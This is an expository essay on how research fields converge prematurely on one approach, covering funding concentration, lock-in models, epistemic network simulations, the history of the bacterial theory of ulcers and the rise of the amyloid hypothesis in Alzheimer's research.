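# Premature convergence of research fields, and funding diversity as a remedy

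## What premature convergence is and how a research field gets there

A research field converges prematurely when it settles on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives well enough to rule them out. An approach here is any hypothesis, method or research agenda that competes with others for the same people and money. Computer scientists use the phrase for a search program that stops at a mediocre answer because all its candidate solutions have become alike. Critics of science funding make a similar complaint about whole disciplines, most famously Alzheimer's research. They say the amyloid hypothesis, which blames the disease on a protein fragment that builds up in the brain, crowded out its rivals for decades. They usually propose funding diversity as the remedy, which means spreading money over more approaches than the field would choose if left alone.

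### Justified and premature consensus

Every successful field converges, so convergence is not a fault in itself. Chemists, for example, were right to stop working on phlogiston. A field that never dropped any of its rival theories would waste money on bad ones, and in medicine some patients would also get the worse treatment. Philosophers of science therefore tend to recommend transient diversity, in which researchers pursue a variety of approaches long enough to test the alternatives and then come to agree.

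A justified consensus and a premature one look the same from outside. In both, one approach has most of the money and its supporters fill the review panels. The consensus is justified if the rival approaches were tested and failed, and premature if they never had the resources to run the tests.

Measurements of concentration cannot show whether a field converged prematurely. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly keywords were spread across 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all keywords are equally common) towards 1 (only one keyword is used). The coefficient barely moved until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of 918,862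 moves by researchers between the subfields of AI, systems and theory, 53.81% ended in AI. All moves out of AI are among the remaining 46.19%, so there were at least 70,000 more moves in than out.

Computer science has concentrated on AI, but it would also have done so if AI were simply the best thing to work on, and Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They worry that a winning approach uses up the variety its successor would have come from, so even a correct consensus would do harm later. In their data, the share of new ideas jumps after each breakthrough and then declines. They count any noun that appears in at least ten papers two years in a row as an idea. This is a crude proxy, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

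### Who pays, and what the money buys

People often confuse funder concentration with approach concentration. Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources, while approach concentration is the degree to which its work goes into a few approaches, regardless of who funds it.

Suppose two countries each spend $100 million a year fighting a wheat blight. In the first, a single ministry provides all the money and splits it equally between resistant breeds, fungicides, crop rotation and a harmless mould that competes with the blight. In the second, ten foundations provide $10 million each, and all of them fund resistant breeds because they consult the same plant breeders. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares, so a monopoly scores 1. By this measure, the first country scores 1 for funders and 0.25 for approaches, while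 the second scores 0.1 for funders and 1 for approaches.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) warns that centralised funding bodies can limit the range of approaches that get funded. That is plausible as a tendency, but the ministry shows that it doesn't always happen, and the foundations show that adding funders doesn't always help.

The ministry's score of 0.25 makes its funding look more diverse than it is, though. All four of its approaches assume that a fungus causes the blight, so if the cause is a virus, all four will fail together. This is correlated failure, in which several approaches fail at once because they share a false assumption. Any count of approaches depends on how the person counting divides them.

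### How money narrows a field

Suppose one approach gets slightly ahead, perhaps for good reasons. Funding can widen the gap through at least four channels.

Funders ask active scientists to judge applications, so when most active scientists follow the leading approach, most reviewers do too. If they score rival work lower, the leading approach gains a further advantage. The most careful evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them. Li called a reviewer "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Committees mix permanent members with less influential temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of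 related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members. Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Part of that was bias, but the related reviewers also knew more and were better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area. Li estimated that removing their influence would, on balance, lower the quality of NIH-supported research by two to three percent. Li is more cautious in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

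This result is less reassuring about convergence than it sounds. Li measured quality by publications and citations, and most of the people doing the citing follow the dominant approach, so a committee that underfunded a good rival approach could still score well. Citing someone also doesn't necessarily mean sharing their approach. However, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) refers to a blinded experiment in which reviewers judged applications more harshly the closer the applications were to their own expertise, which would slow convergence. Panels at the NIH probably do favour their own approach on average, but it would be rash to assume that panels everywhere do.

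Review rules can also shift power towards the researchers who produce the most papers. Several computer science conferences now require authors to review in proportion to how much they submit. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 scientists, five of them prolific. The more closely each scientist's share of the reviewing matched their share of the submissions, the more the accepted topics clustered around a few tastes. They chose the parameters by hand and offer the simulation only to show that the mechanism can work.

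The second channel is the training of students. Laboratories need grants to pay doctoral students, so the next generation learns the methods of the approach that has money. In the computer science data, early-career researchers mostly stayed in the subfield where they trained, and those who switched were established scientists in mid-career. A few years of lopsided grants can therefore shape a field long after the grants end.

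Once a field has bred the laboratory animals, calibrated the instruments and collected the datasets that suit one approach, the next experiment using that approach is cheap. Researchers pursuing a rival approach must pay for their equipment before they can show a result, so their experiments look like poor value even to an unbiased reviewer.

The last channel is the applicants, who propose what they expect to be funded. At the NIH, according to Li, applicants usually know who most of the permanent reviewers are, suggest a preferred committee and get their first choice. Committees reject more than 80 percent of applicants. For large grants, they also expect such strong preliminary results that researchers often apply with work they have nearly finished, so researchers need earlier funding to win a grant. Someone with an unpopular idea may sensibly shelve it and propose something else. This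 makes starvation hard to document, because funders only have records of the applications they received.

Funders are also slow to withdraw from a declining field. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) examines biomedical subfields that boomed and then lost the attention of other scientists. New funding peaked before the collapse, then fell much more slowly than it had risen, so funders kept paying for work that the wider community seemed to find less relevant.

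### Increasing returns and lock-in

All four channels make the leading approach more attractive because it leads. Economists call this increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1983) analyzes what happens when two technologies compete under increasing returns.

In Arthur's model, newcomers arrive one at a time in random order, and each commits permanently to technology A or technology B. Half of them, type R, initially prefer A, and the other half, type S, initially prefer B. A newcomer's payoff from a technology is a fixed personal preference plus a bonus for each earlier adopter of that technology. For type R, the payoff is a_R + r·n_A from A and b_R + r·n_B from B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each. The formula for type S is the same, but with a_S, b_S and s.

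While the numbers stay close, everyone follows personal preference, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random, like the count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. But once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, S newcomers also choose A, because the bonus for joining the crowd outweighs their preference for B. Likewise, R newcomers switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Past either threshold, every newcomer picks the leader and the lead can only grow. If a preference is worth 2 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 20, and a random walk takes 441 arrivals on average to exceed it. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead, it takes 121. In this symmetrical case, A and B are equally likely to win.

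In that end state, called lock-in, the leading approach stays ahead because it is ahead, even if an alternative would do better. In a variant of Arthur's example, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but B improves faster with adoption and would be the better choice for any group of more than thirty. The first adopter sensibly takes A, as does everyone after, so B never gets the users it needs to improve. Small subsidies will not undo this, because A's advantage grows with every adoption. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that rational guesses about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse. A doctoral student makes this kind of guess when choosing a laboratory.

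Arthur's model of lock-in fits some fields better than others. Repeated experimental failures make an approach less attractive, however many people work on it. A crowded approach also leaves newcomers fewer unclaimed problems. In Arthur's model, if each adoption makes a technology less attractive to later adopters, both technologies end up sharing the market. Lock-in is most likely where evidence arrives slowly or can be interpreted in several ways, because an approach's popularity then influences researchers long before its results do.

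Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applied the theory to nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan reports that people consider this design inferior to others, and he attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines, so it funded light-water designs. When a civilian market opened, manufacturers already had experience with light water, and each new order added to it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also reports that light water was not an obvious choice at a time when gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate. Light water's head start is well documented, but its inferiority is harder to prove because no rival design ever had as many orders for manufacturers to learn from.

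In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. They distinguish cases in which history picked one of several equally good options, cases in which the choice turned out badly but nobody could have known, and cases in which someone knew better, or could have, and the bad choice was still made. They argue that only an avoidable error counts as a failure, and that such errors should be rare because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by backing it. They rework Arthur's example as two towns competing for 100 firms. A landowner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting the firms, against 1,450 for a landowner in the worse one, so the better town should win.

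This argument is much weaker in science, because nobody owns a hypothesis. A company can patent a drug, but it can't buy the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and profit when the idea proves right. The closest equivalent to an owner is a funder willing to bear early losses. Their other point still holds. If a field backed the wrong approach when nobody could have known better, it was unlucky, and it isn't clear that any funding rule would have saved it.

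### Four tests

To tell these situations apart, each case in the chapters that follow faces the same four questions.

1. Did a credible alternative exist? It has to have been a minority approach, meaning one that informed researchers took seriously at the time but that got a small share of the field's money and people. An idea that looks good only in hindsight does not qualify.
2. Was it starved? Complaints from its supporters are weak evidence, because almost every scientist feels underfunded. Shares of grants, posts or trials are better.
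3. Did funding rather than evidence starve it? Here the order of events matters. If the money dried up after a fair test went badly, the field did its job.
4. Did it later prove better?

A field has converged prematurely if the answer to the first three questions is yes. The fourth question is about how much harm the mistake did, since a field can settle on an approach too early and still, by luck, have picked the right one. A "no" to the fourth question should be interpreted cautiously, because an approach that never got the money for a proper trial had no chance to show whether it worked. The last two questions also depend on what would have happened if the money had been spread differently, which nobody can observe directly. The famous cases are a skewed sample too, because people write histories of the dissenters who won.

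### Forms of the remedy

The most direct remedy is to reserve part of the budget for minority approaches. Mabrok (2026) argues for this in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, comparing science to an optimisation program that always takes the steepest step downhill and so ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. To keep other approaches under exploration, Mabrok says, funding agencies should give a fixed percentage of their budgets to programmes that explicitly challenge the foundations of the dominant approach. The proposal rests on an analogy and has not been trialled. It also leaves open who decides whether an outsider is credible. If the usual reviewers decide, their preferences will again influence who gets funded. If nobody does, the money may go to cranks or to conventional researchers who present their work as unorthodox.

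A second option is to have several independent funders, so that an applicant rejected by one can try another. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* proposes a "competition policy" for research along these lines, under which funders would make sure that independent groups check important facts and that researchers approach critical problems from more than one direction. The funders need to judge applications independently as well as have separate money, as the ten wheat foundations show.

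Funders can also give grants to people instead of projects. Scientists with secure funding for some years don't have to guess what a committee wants to read, so this reform reduces the pressure on applicants to conform more than any other does. But the funder still has to choose the people, and if it chooses by track record, it will mostly pick those who succeeded within the leading approach.

Prizes avoid that choice by paying for a result regardless of the method. They need a goal the funder can define in advance and a judge can verify, so they suit a longitude clock better than a theory of dementia. Because the money arrives only after the work is done, researchers need another source of funding for the attempt, which is hardest to find for those who have already failed to win ordinary grants.

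## Stomach ulcers and the formal models of scientific diversity

Money reserved for a minority approach usually comes from the approach that most experts think will work. A funder therefore needs some idea of what diversity is worth. Philosophers of science have tried to work this out with mathematical models of research communities, and the historical case they cite most often is research on stomach ulcers.

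### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the upper intestine. Their main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can clear. For most of the twentieth century, however, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid and treated them by reducing the acid.

Two bacteriologists proposed the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1875, long before it was accepted, and by 1900 several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no bacteria living in the stomach lining and concluded that contamination explained the earlier sightings. In the usual account, this one study shut down the bacterial theory for a generation. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with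 antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him.

Palmer missed the bacteria because he used a hematoxylin and eosin stain, which is excellent for showing tissue structure but unsuitable for finding spiral bacteria (Šešelja and Straßer, *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*). A silver stain would have shown them.

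Acid treatment controlled ulcers but did not cure them, and by 1978 specialists were openly reporting that symptoms came back when treatment stopped. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren, using a silver stain, saw the bacteria in a human stomach. Most colleagues did not believe Warren or his collaborator Barry Marshall. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers then replicated their findings, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

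### How sensible scientists can lose the better theory

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman described, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, how a group of reasonable researchers could permanently abandon a better treatment. He later illustrated the idea with the ulcer story, because nobody in it seemed to have behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, so his colleagues had good reason to trust it over scattered reports.

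In Zollman's simplest example, four researchers know an old treatment well and have just heard of a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses whichever treatment looks better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get disappointing results. Such results have a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

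Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, each disappointing result then multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher began with odds of almost 2 to 1. Her own result lowers them to about 1.3 to 1, and her colleague's to about 0.86 to 1, a 46 percent chance. She gives up on the new treatment, and so does everyone else. They learn nothing about it by using the old one, so they never discover the mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If she had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have favoured the new treatment and tested it again.

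The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process over many rounds:

1. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Treatment B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. In Zollman's simulations the two possibilities are 50.1 and 49.9 percent, and the truth is 50.1.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better.
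3. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the treatment she currently thinks is better.
4. She sees her own results and those of the scientists she is connected to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
5. The simulation stops when everyone uses A, or when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that B is better.

The evidence in this setting is very noisy. Even though B is better, about 46 percent of runs of 1,000 trials will show fewer than 500 successes.

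Zollman compared three ways of connecting the scientists. In a cycle they form a ring, and each sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one scientist is also connected to everybody. In a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. He ran each version 10,000 times, and the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. A run of unlucky results in a ring initially reaches only two colleagues, so scientists elsewhere keep testing B. But good results also spread slowly in a ring, and when the complete network did find the better treatment, it was much faster.

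The same pattern appeared when he tried every possible network of three to six scientists. The best predictor of success was the share of possible connections that existed, and networks with a smaller share succeeded more often. Four of the five most reliable networks of six had so few connections that losing any one of them would have split the group. The five fastest were each missing at most three of the possible connections. When A was the better treatment, every network ended up with A, and the number of connections affected only how long it took. In a field whose leading approach is right, restricting communication therefore only delays agreement.

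### What extra testing buys

A smaller example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one is known to cure 50 percent. Doctors try the new treatment on ten patients and tell everyone the result. If it cures four or fewer, the whole profession drops it. This will happen about 17 percent of the time.

Now suppose three groups each treat ten patients before sharing any results, and the treatment survives if at least one group cures five or more. The profession abandons it only if all three groups cure fewer than five, which happens about 0.5 percent of the time (0.166 cubed).

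Part of this improvement comes from having 30 patients instead of 10. If the three groups pooled their results and dropped the treatment when it cured fewer than half of the 30, they would lose it about 10 percent of the time. The rest comes from continuing to study the treatment if even one group gets an encouraging result.

That leniency does harm when the new treatment is worse. If it cures only 40 percent of patients, every ten who receive it mean one fewer cure on average, so the first round of tests leads to three fewer cures instead of one. The bad treatment is also harder to get rid of. A single run of ten would end it 63 percent of the time, but all three groups would give up together only 25 percent of the time, leaving at least one group to carry on in the other 75 percent. Three extra failures would be well worth accepting to avoid thirty years of the wrong ulcer treatment, but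 a field that tests fifty bad ideas for every good one would have such failures with each bad idea.

Stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation. In a second version of the model, from 2010, the scientists consider every possible success rate, and some hold their opinions much more firmly than others. One scientist's initial opinion might be equivalent to having seen four successes and four failures, and another's to having seen a thousand of each. Both would expect a success rate of 50 percent. After eight successes in twelve new trials, the first would expect 60 percent and the second 50.1 percent.

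When opinions were firm enough, the ranking of the networks reversed and the complete network did best, because no single run of bad luck could change everyone's mind. But when opinions were firm and communication was sparse, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. This result led Zollman to speak of transient diversity, since a group also fails if its diversity never gives way to agreement.

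### Kitcher's division of labour

Zollman's scientists divide up the work because they happen to disagree. Earlier researchers studied how a community should divide it deliberately. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) opens with the phlogiston theory, which was dead by 1804 although almost every chemist in Europe had favoured it thirty years earlier. Dividing the work deliberately is difficult because a community may need some of its members to work on theories they think are probably wrong.

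Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease. There are two rival hypotheses, with a 60 percent chance that the first is true, a 30 percent chance that the second is, and a 10 percent chance that neither is. A laboratory working on the true hypothesis has a 30 percent chance of proving it. If the first hypothesis is true and n laboratories work on it, the chance that they all fail is 0.7^n. The overall chance of proving the first hypothesis is therefore 0.6(1 − 0.7^n). With m laboratories on the second, the chance of proving it is 0.3(1 − 0.7^m). At most one hypothesis is true, so the total chance of success is the sum of the two.

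| Laboratories on the favourite | Laboratories on the rival | Chance that someone finds the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 72% |
| 7 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% |

If all ten laboratories pursue the hypothesis most likely to be true, the community succeeds 58 percent of the time. The success rate peaks at about 76 percent when six laboratories pursue this favourite and four pursue its rival. The tenth laboratory on the favourite adds very little, because the other nine would probably have found the answer anyway, while the first laboratory on the rival adds nine percentage points. The exact split makes little difference to the success rate as long as the rival gets a reasonable share.

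Kitcher's solution relies on scientists' ambition. Suppose the first laboratory to prove its hypothesis gets all the credit, and laboratories working on the same hypothesis are equally likely to be first. If all ten work on the favourite, each has a 5.8 percent chance of getting the credit, while one that switched to the rival would have a 9 percent chance. Laboratories gain by switching until two work on the rival. A third would reduce its chance from 7.1 to 6.6 percent by switching, so it stays with the favourite. This division raises the community's chance of success to 72 percent, which is most of the possible improvement, without any planning by a funder.

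This only works if the laboratories can switch. If review panels won't fund work on the rival hypothesis, scientists can't move to it, however ambitious they are. They must also know how many others are working on each hypothesis and how much each extra laboratory helps. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg weakened the idealizations in Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens. The results did not hold up, and under some conditions they reversed. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

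### How often sharing less would help

Zollman's result is also fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when B was better by 0.01 instead of 0.001. The advantage vanished at a difference of 0.025 or more. This is unsurprising, because at 0.025 only about 5 percent of runs are misleading, compared with 46 percent in Zollman's setting.

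Larger groups also had little to gain from having fewer connections. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time and the cycle 100 percent of the time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

Sharing less therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the approaches are almost equally good, there are few researchers, or each batch of data is small. Some real fields are probably like this, particularly those where trials are slow and expensive. But when the approaches are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little damage. In Zollman's original setting, it means one fewer success per thousand trials. The model is more worrying for fields with small samples, because sharing less can help there even when the approaches differ more.

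Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would prefer that researchers keep investigating both theories, or require more evidence before dropping one. A later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the first idea. In each round, its scientists have a fixed probability of trying the option that looks worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a probability of 5 percent, the cycle still did better than the complete network. At 35 percent the complete network did better, so sharing everything does no harm in a community that is sure to keep testing its alternatives.

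### Whether the ulcer story fits

The history that made the model famous may also be wrong. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid". Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those went into any detail. If researchers had already dropped the bacterial theory, Palmer's study can't have been the reason.

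Researchers had other reasons to drop the bacterial hypothesis. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and later researchers could not replicate their findings. Surgeons had discovered that cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, worked well as a treatment. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, and some searched for an "ulcer personality". By the 1940s few people saw the question as a simple choice between acid and bacteria, although the model represents it that way.

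The search covers only English-language papers that PubMed lists under the causes of ulcers, and software indexed 80 of the 186 entries without human checking. Still, it is hard to believe that a theory with many active supporters would appear so rarely in ten years of papers.

The story may even support the opposite conclusion. Radomski and colleagues note that Freedberg and Barron had earlier warned that Palmer's staining method was unsuitable, and that Palmer cited their paper. A widely read mistake reaches more people who might notice it, yet nobody seems to have acted on the warning. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial theory still deserved work in the 1950s and that information flowed too poorly among ulcer researchers, the reverse of Zollman's diagnosis.

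Ulcers are therefore a weaker example of premature convergence than they are reputed to be. A minority of researchers worked on the bacterial approach, at least in the early decades, hardly anyone did by the 1940s, and it later proved better. But failed replications and a misleading experiment explain much of its decline, and there is no good evidence that funders denied it money. Radomski and colleagues suggest checking the period's funding applications to see whether any proposals for bacterial work were rejected. Marshall has blamed the financial interests of drug companies for part of the delay in accepting the discovery, but that delay came thirty years after Palmer.

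### Ways to keep alternatives alive

The models still support the modest conclusion that a community does better on hard problems if it tests the alternatives for longer. Simulations have produced this effect in many ways besides limiting communication. In different simulations, scientists favour evidence that suits them, groups distrust each other, companies keep their results secret, or a dominant group ignores what a marginalised group reports.

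Few of these would make sensible policy. Secrecy mainly benefits the companies, which learn from everyone else's data while withholding their own. Ignoring marginalised researchers is unjust, and it can leave the dominant group with the worse theory. Too much bias or distrust can also make a disagreement permanent.

Limiting communication is hardly more practical. Journals could publish more slowly and funders could pay for fewer conferences, but nobody would know in advance whether the problem was hard enough for this to help. Short periods of separate work are easier to defend. For example, the four imaging teams of the Event Horizon Telescope each made their own picture of a black hole before comparing results. That protected them from copying each other's mistakes, though they were testing different methods, not rival theories.

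Funders can create diversity by reserving part of the budget for minority approaches, much as a sensible gambler mostly plays the slot machine with the best record but occasionally tries another. Scientists don't have to be stubborn or badly informed for this to work, and everyone can see all the results.

Keeping a field's approaches diverse is harder in practice than in a model. A laboratory full of specialised equipment can't change direction every year, so the minority approach needs long grants. People who work on an unlikely idea are less likely to make a discovery, so it is only fair to compensate them for the risk to their careers. Experts may also disagree about which ideas are promising. One answer is a weighted lottery, in which reviewers reject the clearly bad applications and grants are drawn at random from the rest, with better odds for the approaches the reviewers prefer. In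 medicine, ethics sets a further limit, because doctors shouldn't enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they believe is inferior.

This kind of coordination is easiest where one or two funders dominate. The ministry in the wheat blight example could split its budget four ways on its own, while the ten foundations would have to negotiate. Private industry, which funds about 72 percent of American research and development, is even harder to coordinate.

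Scientists could also change whom they imitate. One group of models treats a research approach as a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular method or instrument, where the value of each choice depends on several of the others. Changing one choice at a time leads to an approach that no single change can improve, but a better one may exist, so scientists in these models also copy their colleagues. One simulation compared two communities of 100 scientists. Members of the first always copied the best approach among their contacts, while members of the second copied any approach that beat their own, chosen at random. The first community led early on, but the second usually ended with better approaches because it had explored more alternatives. Its advantage was less reliable when scientists copied each other in every round, because they had no time to improve what they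 had copied. In a mixed community, those who copied the best did well early on and also benefited from the others' exploration, so individuals have little incentive to explore.

Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, further weaken the case for restricting communication. They used a similar model but let scientists judge the same approach by different legitimate standards. These communities gained substantially when members shared everything they had tried, including what they considered worthless, because an approach that one scientist rejected could be what another needed. The nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, for instance, modelled photosynthesis to improve crops, and later researchers with different aims could still build on such models. A funder who wants diversity might therefore ask grant holders to publish their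 failures.

### Minorities facing an established consensus

Most of these models start without a consensus, but a minority approach usually faces a majority that has already agreed on another one. *Challenging the Consensus* (Heydari Fard, 2025) simulates that situation with forty agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. The majority agrees on a poor solution, worth 0.290, while a minority of 20 percent agrees on a better one, worth 0.619. Agents also prefer to conform, so half of a solution's appeal comes from its quality and half from the share of neighbours in the same group who hold it.

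The whole population adopted the better solution in 25 percent of runs when the minority was scattered and in 88 percent when it was clustered. A scattered member typically has no allies nearby, so the better solution seems to be worth half of 0.619, or 0.31. A neighbour in the majority with three like-minded neighbours values the worse solution at half of 0.290 plus half of 0.75, or 0.52. The minority member sees this higher value and switches. Inside a cluster, allies raise the value of the better solution in the same way, so it survives long enough to spread.

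A minority with a worse solution almost never won over the majority, even when its members were clustered. This suggests that protecting minorities need not mean protecting cranks, but the result depends on agents being able to see how good a neighbour's solution is. Scientists often can't judge this in a field where evidence arrives slowly. Clustering also made agreement slower on average. Heydari Fard found that the minority needed to agree among themselves from the start.

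The result suggests that a funder might achieve more by supporting one institute devoted to a minority approach than by spreading the same money over isolated grants in departments that follow the majority.

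## How the amyloid hypothesis came to dominate Alzheimer's research

Many scientists have accused funders, on the record, of keeping money from alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis. One of them used to run the US government's Alzheimer's programme. By contrast, there is no good evidence that funders kept money from the bacterial theory of ulcers.

### The hypothesis and the genetic case for it

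In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had developed dementia in middle age. He found sticky clumps, now called plaques, between the nerve cells, and tangled threads inside the cells. In the 1980s biochemists found that the plaques consist largely of amyloid-beta, a short fragment that enzymes cut from a bigger molecule, the amyloid precursor protein (APP). They also found that the tangles consist of a different protein, tau.

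The amyloid cascade hypothesis puts these findings in causal order. Under this hypothesis, amyloid-beta builds up first and leads to plaques, then to tangles, the death of nerve cells and finally dementia (Reitz, 2012, *Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*). If this is correct, a drug that clears amyloid-beta from the brain, or stops the body from making it, should halt the disease if given early enough.

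Much of the support for the amyloid hypothesis came from genetics. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, and nearly all who reach fifty develop Alzheimer's disease. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong found the same amyloid protein in both conditions. According to *The past, present and future of Alzheimer's disease*, they suggested that the genetic defect in Alzheimer's lay on chromosome 21. Three years later, researchers found the APP gene there.

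The most persuasive evidence came from an English family described in Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher in Nottingham, wrote to the geneticist John Hardy that her father and several of her aunts and uncles had developed Alzheimer's in their mid-fifties. In November 1990 Hardy's team found that the family had a mutation in the APP gene that made them produce too much amyloid-beta. Plaques could be either a cause or a result of the disease, but the disease can't have caused an inherited mutation. Researchers later traced other inherited cases to two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, whose proteins help cut up APP.

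Hardy and Gerald Higgins named the hypothesis in a short article in *Science* in 1992. They proposed that Alzheimer's might have the same cause in everyone as it did in these families. This generalization was the weakest step in the argument, because the Jennings family's form of the disease affects only about 600 families worldwide, and most patients fall ill after 65 without any such mutation.

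The mutations might also do harm in some other way. The neuroscientist Rachael Neve (2022), whose laboratory was one of the first four to clone the APP gene, recalls that she and Bruce Yankner published a study in 1989 in which a longer fragment of APP killed nerve cells in a dish but amyloid-beta did not. In 1991 a pathologist reported that some old people had died with plaques but no dementia. The hypothesis therefore faced reasonable objections from the start, though no rival had evidence as strong as the genetic evidence for amyloid.

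Amyloid researchers soon had better tools as well. By the mid-1990s Athena Neurosciences, a small San Francisco company, had bred mice with a mutated human gene. The mice developed amyloid plaques and memory problems, and removing the amyloid partly restored their memory. Any laboratory with these mice could test an amyloid drug fairly cheaply, while supporters of most other explanations had no comparable animal.

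### How funders and companies came to back it

The US National Institute on Aging (NIA), the part of the NIH that funds most dementia research, committed to Alzheimer's disease before the amyloid hypothesis existed. In the early 1970s doctors regarded senility as a normal part of ageing and used "Alzheimer's disease" only for a rare dementia of middle age. A few researchers then argued that much of senility was the same disease, because the brains of both groups often looked alike at autopsy. *Controversial Past, Splendid Present, Unpredictable Future* gives much of the credit for the change to the neurologist Robert Katzman, the pathologist Robert Terry and the NIA's first director, Robert Butler.

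Butler had a political reason to agree with them. According to APM Reports (2019), an American public radio documentary unit, he thought the public would pay to cure a disease but not to study ageing. He told Congress that Alzheimer's was the polio of geriatrics, and he helped found what became the Alzheimer's Association, a charity that lobbies for research money and awards grants. Zaven Khachaturian, one of the institute's first employees and later its head of Alzheimer's research, admitted to APM Reports that they had defined the disease very broadly to bring in funding.

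Defining a disease by plaques and tangles leads researchers to look for its cause in them and to pay less attention to people who have dementia without plaques. Later brain scans suggested that these people make up a quarter to a third of all cases. After the genetic discoveries, Khachaturian could simply tell Congress that scientists had found the gene and the molecule, and that removing the molecule would solve the disease. In 1988, Glenner wrote to a Senate committee that a drug was likely by the turn of the century. An institute that has to ask politicians for money every year will naturally prefer a hypothesis that offers a drug target and an expected date for a treatment.

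Khachaturian says that during the 1990s, supporters of the hypothesis became the majority on the NIH committees that judge grant applications and among the reviewers for leading journals. Most of the successful scientists in the field worked on amyloid by then, so this could happen without any conspiracy.

Most drug companies bet on amyloid, though one might have expected competitors with their own money to try a wider range of approaches. Raymond Tesi, who spent years looking for investors in a treatment for brain inflammation, said that every company asked the same leading academics what to do and got the same answer. The ten foundations in the wheat blight example likewise all consulted the same plant breeders.

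Drug company managers also had their careers to consider. A veteran industry scientist told Sharon Begley of the health news site STAT that executives whose amyloid drug failed could say they had followed the best academic advice, an excuse they would not have had if they had backed something else. Begley reported this in *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* (2019).

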